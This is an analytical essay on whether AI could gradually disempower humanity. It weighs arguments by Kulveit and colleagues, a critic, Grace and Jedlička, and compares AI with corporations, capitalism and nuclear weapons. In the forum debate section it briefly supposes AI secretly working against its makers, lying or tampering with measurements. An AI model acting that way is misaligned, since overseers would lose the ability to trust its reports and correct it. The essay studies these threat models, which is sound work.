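Handing work over to AI can also become hard to reverse because people stop preparing to do it. If a young translator expects AI to take over the profession, she has good reason to train for something else, and firms have little reason to train her. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A country that later wanted human translators back might find that the last good ones had retired. It could train new ones over several years if enough of the old ones could still teach.

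Keeping a person in charge of an AI system doesn't guarantee that anyone can intervene. Chin and colleagues describe someone overseeing an assembly process that is too complicated to follow. The overseer may be unable to decide what to do and so do nothing, leaving the process without oversight. This failure is predictable because the job is beyond the person assigned to it. If a bank requires an employee to approve 2,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour shift, for example, the employee has about 14 seconds for each one.

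On the other hand, AI could give people new remedies. The treaty on ozone was much easier to carry out once chemists had found substitutes for CFCs, and AI that speeds up research could produce substitutes for other harmful products. AI could also make public policy easier to change. A minister who wants tax officials to treat small businesses more leniently may have to retrain thousands of people, some of whom will resist. With AI officials, she could change one set of instructions overnight. That would help voters who had elected her to make the change, but it would equally help a minister who wanted to punish her opponents.

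### Whether there would be enough time

AI could speed up both harmful trends and the response to them. In the model of delay, harm grew by 2 units a year towards a point of no return at 50. People took eight years to notice the harm, four to decide what to do and three to act.

Suppose AI makes the trend five times as fast, so that harm grows by 10 units a year. People would then have only five years. Even if AI monitoring let them notice the problem on the first day, deciding and acting would still take seven years, and harm would reach 70 units. If AI cut the time needed to notice, decide and act to a quarter, the lag would fall to less than four years and harm would peak at 37.5 units. To reverse the trend, people would also have to remove more than 10 units a year, which is more than twice what they could remove in the original case.

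The example suggests that speeding up one step is not enough if the others stay slow. AI can already read documents and analyse data faster than people, so it may shorten the noticing step most. Deciding is usually slow for other reasons, such as fixed election dates, the right to a hearing, or the time people need to change their minds, and many of these delays protect someone. Sahoo recommends deliberately keeping some decisions slow so that people keep practising them. This could preserve their skill but leave them less time to use it.

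### Would owners and politicians stay in charge?

A reader who commented at length on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues made the most developed case that aligned AI would preserve people's ability to correct course. The reader agreed that societies probably serve people partly because they need human labour, but thought the likely danger was power passing to a few people and doubted that everyone would lose it.

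The critic's argument assumes that AI systems do not tell serious lies or tamper with measurements if their makers try to prevent it. It also assumes that nobody gives AI systems strong rights, especially the right to own property, until people are confident that those systems share human values. Finally, it assumes that countries do not fight a war so desperate that they would risk destroying humanity to win it.

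If these conditions hold, the owners of AI systems will keep receiving accurate information about what the systems do and will be able to change them. Politicians will be able to do the same with the state's systems. If an economy dominated by AI left most people hungry while it built useless monuments, a politician could easily win an election by promising to stop this. The critic asked the paper's defenders for a concrete story in which shareholders lose their wealth and no politician takes advantage of the public's anger.

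The critic was not certain of the first assumption, and saw perhaps a 20 per cent chance that AI capable of replacing people would secretly work against its makers. But that would be a failure of intent alignment, and gradual disempowerment is supposed to be a concern even if intent alignment succeeds.

Replying in a personal capacity, one of the paper's co-authors agreed that people could probably prevent serious lying, but thought that much harm does not require it. A company can exploit its customers very effectively without telling them anything false. The co-author also accepted that AI systems might not get formal rights, but expected competition to give them decision-making power in practice, because an owner who insisted on approving every decision would lose to one who did not.

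The co-author also doubted that owners would stay usefully informed, since shareholders already know little about what their companies do. The critic answered that companies still mostly serve their shareholders, who do not need to understand a business to receive its profits. This is a good answer about who gets the money but a weaker one about correction, because a shareholder who never learns of a harm has no reason to stop it.

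Competition is the more serious problem, because it can keep owners from correcting course even when they know everything and control their own systems completely. Suppose two firms use an AI system that makes customers anxious and keeps them buying. Each earns 5 a year. If both stopped, each would earn 8, because customers would trust the industry more. If only one stopped, it would earn 2 and its rival 10. Both firms would be better off if they stopped together, but each earns more by continuing, whatever the other does.

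A law that bound both firms would solve this, but politicians would have to pass it. The co-author replied that politicians already leave harmful arrangements in place because of pressure from their own parties, their rivals and other states, so a policy can survive even when its results are obviously bad.

Another participant offered climate change as an example. Scientists have described the danger in detail for decades, and governments have still done too little. The critic was less gloomy about the current path of warming, and wondered why the world is so prosperous if coordination is as hard as the others claimed. The record partly supports both, since governments have lowered the expected warming but emissions have not yet fallen. Prosperity is weaker evidence for the critic than it seems, because much of it comes from markets, which coordinate people who want to trade without requiring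 them to agree on a common remedy.

The critic makes a strong case that the most extreme outcome, in which people starve while machines pursue aims that nobody holds, is unlikely. It would be so bad for so many people, including powerful ones, that someone would probably act to prevent it while they still could. This argument is much weaker for slower losses of control that leave people comfortable, because politicians would not win elections by pointing out that citizens could no longer do something they had not tried to do for years.

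Who can make the correction also matters. If a few owners can change what their AI systems do and everyone else can only hope that they will, most people have lost the ability to correct course, even if every system has stayed aligned. The critic largely accepts that power could concentrate in this way. To that extent, the two sides agree that most people might lose power but disagree about who would end up with it.

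### Evidence that could decide between them

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures of disempowerment, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These would be worth knowing, but both sides expect all of them to rise. The two sides disagree about what would happen when people tried to take a decision back.

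Researchers could therefore collect cases in which someone found that an AI system was doing harm, and count how often its owner changed or withdrew it. If the critic is right, owners will usually do so once the harm is clear. If the co-author is right, they will do so much less often when rivals use the same system and no rule binds them all. If city water companies with no competitors correct their AI no more often than online shops do, competition is probably not the main obstacle.

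Sahoo proposes counting how often people challenge AI decisions, and treats a fall in that count as a sign that they are losing the ability to correct them. But challenges would also fall if the decisions improved. An auditor could separate these explanations by planting mistakes. Suppose she adds 100 wrong decisions to 10,000 real ones each year, with safeguards to prevent harm. If staff catch 80 in the first year and 30 in the fifth, they have become worse at noticing errors, however good the other decisions are.

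Offices could also switch off their AI for a day without warning. Repeating this over several years would show whether the losses that Liu and colleagues measured after a few minutes fade, level off or grow. It would also show how quickly people recover when they go back to doing the work themselves, which has to be measured rather than assumed.

Testing implicit alignment itself will take longer. As some governments come to draw more of their revenue from AI profits, researchers could check whether those governments become less responsive to ordinary citizens than governments that still rely on taxes from work. They should start measuring before the change, because the dispute over oil has lasted partly for lack of good records from before the oil revenue began. If governments stay responsive even where AI provides most of their revenue, implicit alignment matters less than Kulveit and colleagues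 believe. If responsiveness falls, citizens may already have less power to make their governments listen by the time they learn of it.

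## Whether the distinction answers the charge of proving too much

Evidence about taxes and responsive governments might one day show that the worry about gradual disempowerment is mistaken. People who object that humanity was never in control think they can dismiss the worry without that evidence. But the objection's first two premises both use the word "control", and in each it could mean choosing outcomes or being able to correct course.

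### The objection with each meaning of "control"

If "control" means authorship of outcomes throughout, the argument runs as follows.

1. For humanity to be disempowered is for humanity to lose authorship of outcomes.
2. Humanity never had authorship of outcomes.
3. Nobody can lose what they never had.
4. So AI systems that do what their users want cannot disempower humanity.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 2 is true of full authorship. But someone who fears gradual disempowerment has no reason to accept premise 1. They can agree that humanity never chose the overall shape of its future, and that AI therefore cannot take that choice away, while still fearing that humanity will lose the power to change course.

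Now suppose "control" means corrective capacity throughout.

1. For humanity to be disempowered is for humanity to lose corrective capacity.
2. Humanity never had corrective capacity.
3. Nobody can lose what they never had.
4. So AI systems that do what their users want cannot disempower humanity.

This version is also valid, and it concerns what people fear losing. But the phasing out of CFCs shows that premise 2 is false. Because corrective capacity always concerns a particular trend, the objector can retreat to the narrower premise that humanity has never been able to reverse a trend that gives a large and lasting advantage to those who go along with it. CFCs are not a counterexample, since the substitutes were cheap. A fall in carbon dioxide emissions might become one, but emissions have not yet fallen.

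The narrower premise may be true, but it is not reassuring. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a drug cannot take away her immunity to measles because she never had any. If the doctor is right, the patient has good reason to avoid people with measles. Likewise, if humanity has never been able to reverse trends like the spread of AI, then AI may not remove any power to correct course, and "disempower" may be the wrong word, but nobody could do much if the trend went badly.

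The objection is most persuasive when the meaning of "control" changes partway through, a mistake philosophers call equivocation. Premise 1 sounds right if control means being able to correct course, and premise 2 sounds right if it means choosing outcomes. The same mistake can be made about aircraft. Pilots can lose control if the elevators jam, because these hinged parts of the tail tilt the nose up and down. But no pilot has ever controlled the winds and queues that decide when a flight arrives. Since nobody can lose what they never had, it would seem to follow that jammed elevators take nothing from a pilot, which is false.

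Lee's remark that "we can't lose what we don't have" could lead readers to make the mistake, but Lee does not make it, because he goes on to recommend nudging technology in a better direction. Someone who quotes his remark to dismiss the worry about AI probably does make it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), the researcher Katja Grace lists the vagueness of "control" among the weak points in arguments that AI threatens humanity's survival. She adds that one party can gain control without another losing any. She guesses that people could clear up such problems without giving up the argument.

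Voters have corrective capacity if they can elect a parliament that changes the law on data centres before the trend passes a point of no return, even if that takes several years and a few lost court cases. An objector might reply that this still requires more control than people have, because property rights and courts in a liberal democracy prevent even a large majority from simply ordering a company to shut down a data centre. But corrective capacity does not require that a majority get whatever it wants at once.

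### What Kulveit and colleagues fear losing

This reply works only if the people who worry about gradual disempowerment are worried about losing corrective capacity. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered people as unable to "influence outcomes", which sounds like a loss of authorship, but they also write about AI subverting "traditional mechanisms for course-correction".

Influence is much weaker than authorship, though. A voter influences an election without choosing its result, so people can lose their influence over outcomes even if they never authored any. Influence also differs from corrective capacity. People might choose their own doctors, diets and AI assistants but be unable to change where the economy is heading. They would influence many outcomes, but Kulveit and colleagues would still count them as disempowered in the relative sense. The best explanation is that they can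 no longer correct the trends that matter most.

However, corrective capacity does not cover everything that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They also expect people to lose command of resources, and someone who can't afford food is badly off no matter who controls society's course. They fear losing implicit alignment too, which is partly a protection that nobody controls. For example, when a government keeps people healthy because it needs their taxes, most of those people have never threatened to stop paying.

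Even if humanity had never had either kind of control, it could still lose something valuable when economies and states stopped needing people, just as a sailor who never controlled the wind can still lose a favorable wind. In the control engineers' equations, this would be like a deviation that used to shrink by itself beginning to grow. This answer to the objection does not depend on the distinction between the two senses of control.

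*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter standard than this reply does, because it also requires the loss to be permanent. The analysis therefore separates how much influence people have at a given moment from how likely they are to keep it or regain it.

Czechoslovakia shows why both senses of control matter. Communists took power there in February 1948, and voters could not remove the government until protests brought it down in late 1989. An observer in 1970 would have correctly found that ordinary people had very little influence over the state, but neither that finding nor another ten years without a recovery would have shown that the loss was permanent. A claim of permanence needs evidence about why people could not restore their influence later.

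Kulveit and colleagues also think the loss would be effectively irreversible, so they have much the same end point in mind. They infer this because they expect economies, states and cultures to make each other worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the gradual route as a chain of three steps, each of which needs its own argument: people transfer important decisions to AI, their agency erodes, and they then lose the realistic means of restoring it.

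Suppose, for illustration, that the transfer has a 90 per cent chance of happening, that erosion has a 60 per cent chance of following it, and that the loss of any way back has a 30 per cent chance of following that. The chance of permanent disempowerment by this route is then about 16 per cent (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3). If researchers proved that the transfer would happen, the figure would rise only to 18 per cent, but if they found that the last step was twice as likely, it would rise to 32 per cent. Yet most of the evidence so far is about people handing work to AI, and very little is about whether they could take it back.

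### Corporations and governments

The companion charge is that the argument for gradual disempowerment proves too much, because it would also show that other large changes disempowered humanity long ago. Grace made a similar charge in the AI Impacts article, but she was arguing against the fear that superhuman AI systems with bad goals of their own would take over.

Grace restated that argument with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, and a goal such as maximising revenue can conflict with what people want. They can do things far beyond any individual's ability and can use their money and power to gain more. The same reasoning therefore implies that corporations will take control of the future away from humans. Grace observes that corporations do cause real problems, but that people don't generally think those problems could end humanity.

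A defender could answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to take over. Grace replies that the original argument must then include these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

Kulveit and colleagues meet this demand better than the argument she was criticising. They hold that firms serve people partly because firms need people, and that AI would end this need. They cannot have added this claim just to make an exception for corporations, since their argument would fail without it.

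The people inside a company can restrain it even when its directors don't want them to. In 1994 newspapers reported on internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which a paralegal, Merrell Williams, had secretly copied. One showed that the company's top lawyer had called nicotine addictive in 1963, while the industry was publicly denying it. If an AI system that always did what the directors wanted had sorted those documents, it would not have copied them.

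But corporations face other restraints that AI might leave in place. They compete with each other, and governments can regulate them or break them up, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911. Nobody knows how much of the restraint has come from the people inside them. If most of it came from governments, corporations run by AI could stay under human control for as long as governments did.

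The charge also rests on the false assumption that corporations plainly never disempowered anyone. The East India Company, a British trading firm, ruled much of India for about a century, with a private army of some 200,000 men by the early 1800s. The people it governed could not vote its directors out. Britain took over its territories in 1858 after a large rebellion, and Indians did not gain power over their own government until 1947. The company therefore deprived millions of people of the ability to correct course, though it did not do this to all of humanity or permanently.

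The forum post *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues that Grace chose the wrong comparison, because governments are the most powerful human organisations and have a worse record than corporations. They have built nuclear arsenals that they apparently came close to using several times, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on many people. Replying to a comment, the post's author imagined contacting a second Earth where no organisation was larger than a family and people wanted advice about forming bigger ones. The author thought it would be a mistake to tell them only about corporations.

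The post then names two limits on the harm: no government has ever ruled everybody, and governments do not seem to last forever. Its author thought it plausible, though not probable, that technological and economic change could remove both. This suggests that anyone who wants to set AI apart must explain why it would cause a broader and longer-lasting loss of control than any tyranny would.

### Capitalism

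Some people think humanity has been losing control for at least two centuries, through an economy in which private owners compete for profit. If competitive pressure disempowers people, capitalism seems to have done so long before anyone built an AI system.

But people living under capitalism have corrected many of its harms. A British law of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, and another in 1847 limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours of work a day. Later laws protected unions and introduced pensions. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, uses Karl Marx in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) as an example of how a diagnosis can change the society it describes. Marx predicted conflict between workers and capitalists. Political movements used his analysis to organise workers, and their opponents organised too.

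Changing the whole system has been much harder. François Mitterrand won the French presidency in 1981 promising a break with capitalism, and his government nationalised banks and large industrial firms. Imports rose, money left the country, and the government devalued the franc three times in less than two years. In March 1983 Mitterrand chose to keep France in the European system of exchange rates and turned to austerity. French voters had been able to choose a new direction, but their government could not keep to it without more economic harm than it was willing to accept. Russia left capitalism altogether after 1917 and returned in the 1990s, but the human suffering involved went far beyond any reasonable burden.

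So people have kept much of their ability to correct particular harms, but less of their ability to correct the direction of the economy. Someone who worries about AI can accept this without accepting that capitalism disempowered humanity once and for all, because the ability to correct course comes in degrees and differs from trend to trend. But if they think capitalism has already removed nearly all of that ability, they have to explain what people could still lose to AI.

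The history also suggests why AI might be different. Workers won many of these changes because employers needed their labour and politicians came to need their votes. A mill owner could dismiss one spinner for complaining, but a strike by all of them would stop his machines. If the machines had run without spinners, the same demand for a ten-hour day would have had much less force.

### Nuclear weapons

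Few technologies have been harder to take back than nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

The world now has about 12,000 nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. Governments have reversed most of the increase in numbers, but the danger remains. Nine countries still have nuclear weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026. Once a nuclear war had begun, there would be little time to correct anything, since a long-range missile can reach its target in about half an hour.

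Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People make a choice when they invent something, and again when they adopt or use it. Dafoe used the same image to argue nearly the opposite, that competition forces people through the door. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports both views. Rivalry drove several countries to build the bomb, but Sweden worked towards one and then stopped, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

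Nuclear weapons have endangered almost everyone on Earth for about eighty years, and only a few governments can remove the danger. New Zealand could ban nuclear-armed ships from its ports, but its voters cannot dismantle Russian or American missiles. Most of humanity therefore lacks corrective capacity over nuclear weapons, so the number of people who lack it does not by itself set AI apart.

Nuclear weapons do leave people's other powers mostly intact, because governments that own them still need people to collect taxes, teach children and run ministries. In the 1980s millions of Americans and Europeans marched against the arms race, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their land-based missiles of medium and intermediate range. Historians disagree about how much the marches contributed to the agreement, but governments at least needed the people who marched.

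### The premise that sets AI apart

The comparisons differ in how far people lost corrective capacity, and in what stopped the loss from going further.

| | What people could still correct | Who lacked that power | How long | What limited the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Parliament in London could end its rule | The Indians it governed | About a century, then 89 years under the British Crown | It ruled one region, and a stronger government existed |
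| Capitalism | Working hours, child labour, old-age poverty | People without votes or unions, and to some extent single countries | Two centuries or more | Employers needed workers, and politicians needed votes |
| Nuclear weapons | The number of weapons, testing, some of their spread | Nearly everyone outside a few governments | Since 1945 | Governments still needed their people, and there was some luck |
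| Gradual disempowerment, as feared | Little or nothing | Nearly everyone | Permanently | Unknown |

The distinction between two senses of control does not explain why AI should be treated as a separate case. It identifies what people might lose, but they could have lost the same thing to a trading company or a bomb. Answering the companion charge therefore needs another premise. The three obvious candidates are that the loss would reach nearly everyone, that it would be permanent, and that it would end societies' dependence on people.

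The end of dependence is the most important of these, because it would help to explain the other two. Tyrannies have been limited partly because they depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and on rulers, who die. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and carried out a dead ruler's instructions, a tyranny might outlast the succession disputes that have ended many regimes. If tyrannies still depended on people, it would be much harder to see why a loss of control should last longer than earlier ones.

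This premise is a reasonable extrapolation from mixed evidence, and people could reasonably doubt it. AI can already do some work that once required people, and strikes and refusals have clearly restrained governments and firms. But nobody has seen a society that could do without nearly everyone's work, and oil states still need people for almost everything except revenue.

Competition gives some reason to expect a global loss of human influence, since countries that refuse a useful technology tend to fall behind. But Jedlička points out that AI is developing under very different laws and institutions in the United States, China and the European Union, and expects its effects to differ too. Europe's tradition of workers' rights might soften job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party could restrict how companies use AI. If even one large region kept its people influential, the loss would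 not be global, and that region might help others recover. How likely this is depends on whether the region could stay different for several decades despite competition.

The claim that people would lose their influence permanently has the least support. Even if AI ended societies' dependence on people, someone would still have to show that votes, laws and sympathy could not restore that influence, and that no accident or conflict would give people another chance to regain it.

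These premises save the argument from proving too much. Corporations, markets and warheads all left societies dependent on large numbers of people, so someone can believe that AI would disempower humanity without believing that the other three did. This difference is relevant because the argument is about what happens when that dependence ends. Saying only that AI is newer or more impressive would not be a defence. But the difference only shows that the argument does not lead to an absurd result elsewhere, and the argument could still be wrong about AI.

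### A coherent worry that may not be true

The objection that humanity was never in control therefore fails, because it either misses the worry or needs a premise that is false or doubtful. The worry is also coherent, since people have had some ability to correct some trends and could lose it even if they never chose where history went. Neither point shows that the worry is true, so it still has to be examined separately.

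Jedlička's paper disputes whether the worry is true. It examines the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who described how moderate harms from AI could accumulate until societies collapsed. Jedlička accepts that both are more realistic than stories about a single machine, because they include economics, politics and culture. But he objects that they show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, and that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He argues that they do not adequately explain how people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back.

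People have often fought back against new machines. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička thinks today's opponents could be stronger because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also mentions the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

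Resistance does not always correct anything, though. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the new machines stayed. The Swing rioters had more success. Although the authorities hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia, farmers in many places were slow to bring threshing machines back. The Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI, partly because studios still needed them. Their strike is evidence that people can resist, but also that their power to do so may depend on being needed.

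Jedlička's claim that Kulveit and colleagues leave out all restraining feedback is too strong. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and propose ways to help them do so. But they say much more about how resistance could fail than about when it might succeed, and they don't estimate how strong each side would be.

The strength of a loop matters because a loop that reinforces itself does not always grow without limit. Suppose companies gain 10 units of economic power from AI and use it to win political favours worth another 5. If they use those 5 to gain 2.5 more, and so on, their total gain approaches 20 and stops there. If each 10 units brought another 12 instead, the gains would keep growing until something else stopped them. Writing for AI Impacts about a different loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, Grace notes that feedback can happen at very different rates, so finding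 a loop does not show that an explosion is coming. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop between economic and political power without showing which of these cases it resembles.

Adding more sociology to the story doesn't automatically make it more hopeful, because some of the social processes that Jedlička lists would make the danger worse. He expects that people whose jobs depend on AI companies could join the owners in defending those companies. He also describes how early choices become hard to reverse, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. If banks, hospitals and tax offices were built around a few AI systems, replacing those systems could be much harder than re-laying railway tracks.

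His most original suggestion is that expectations could change the outcome before the technology does. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. In the same way, people who expect AI to take over might act strongly enough to redirect its development, which he calls a "social singularity". A warning about gradual disempowerment could then prove false because people listened to it. They would still have needed the warning, just as children still need the polio vaccine even though few of them catch polio.

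Jedlička doesn't claim to have shown that people would succeed. He admits that his framework cannot yet predict which of these processes would prevail, and that societies may have escaped earlier dangers by luck. He also allows that people could permanently lose control even while living peacefully with AI, and that governments might suppress a revolt and become more secure.

He also thinks events could follow the gradual story for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. The result would then depend heavily on when the unrest came. Strikers could stop a great deal while companies and governments still needed most people's work, but an equally large and angry movement might achieve very little twenty years later, after machines had taken over that work and policing.
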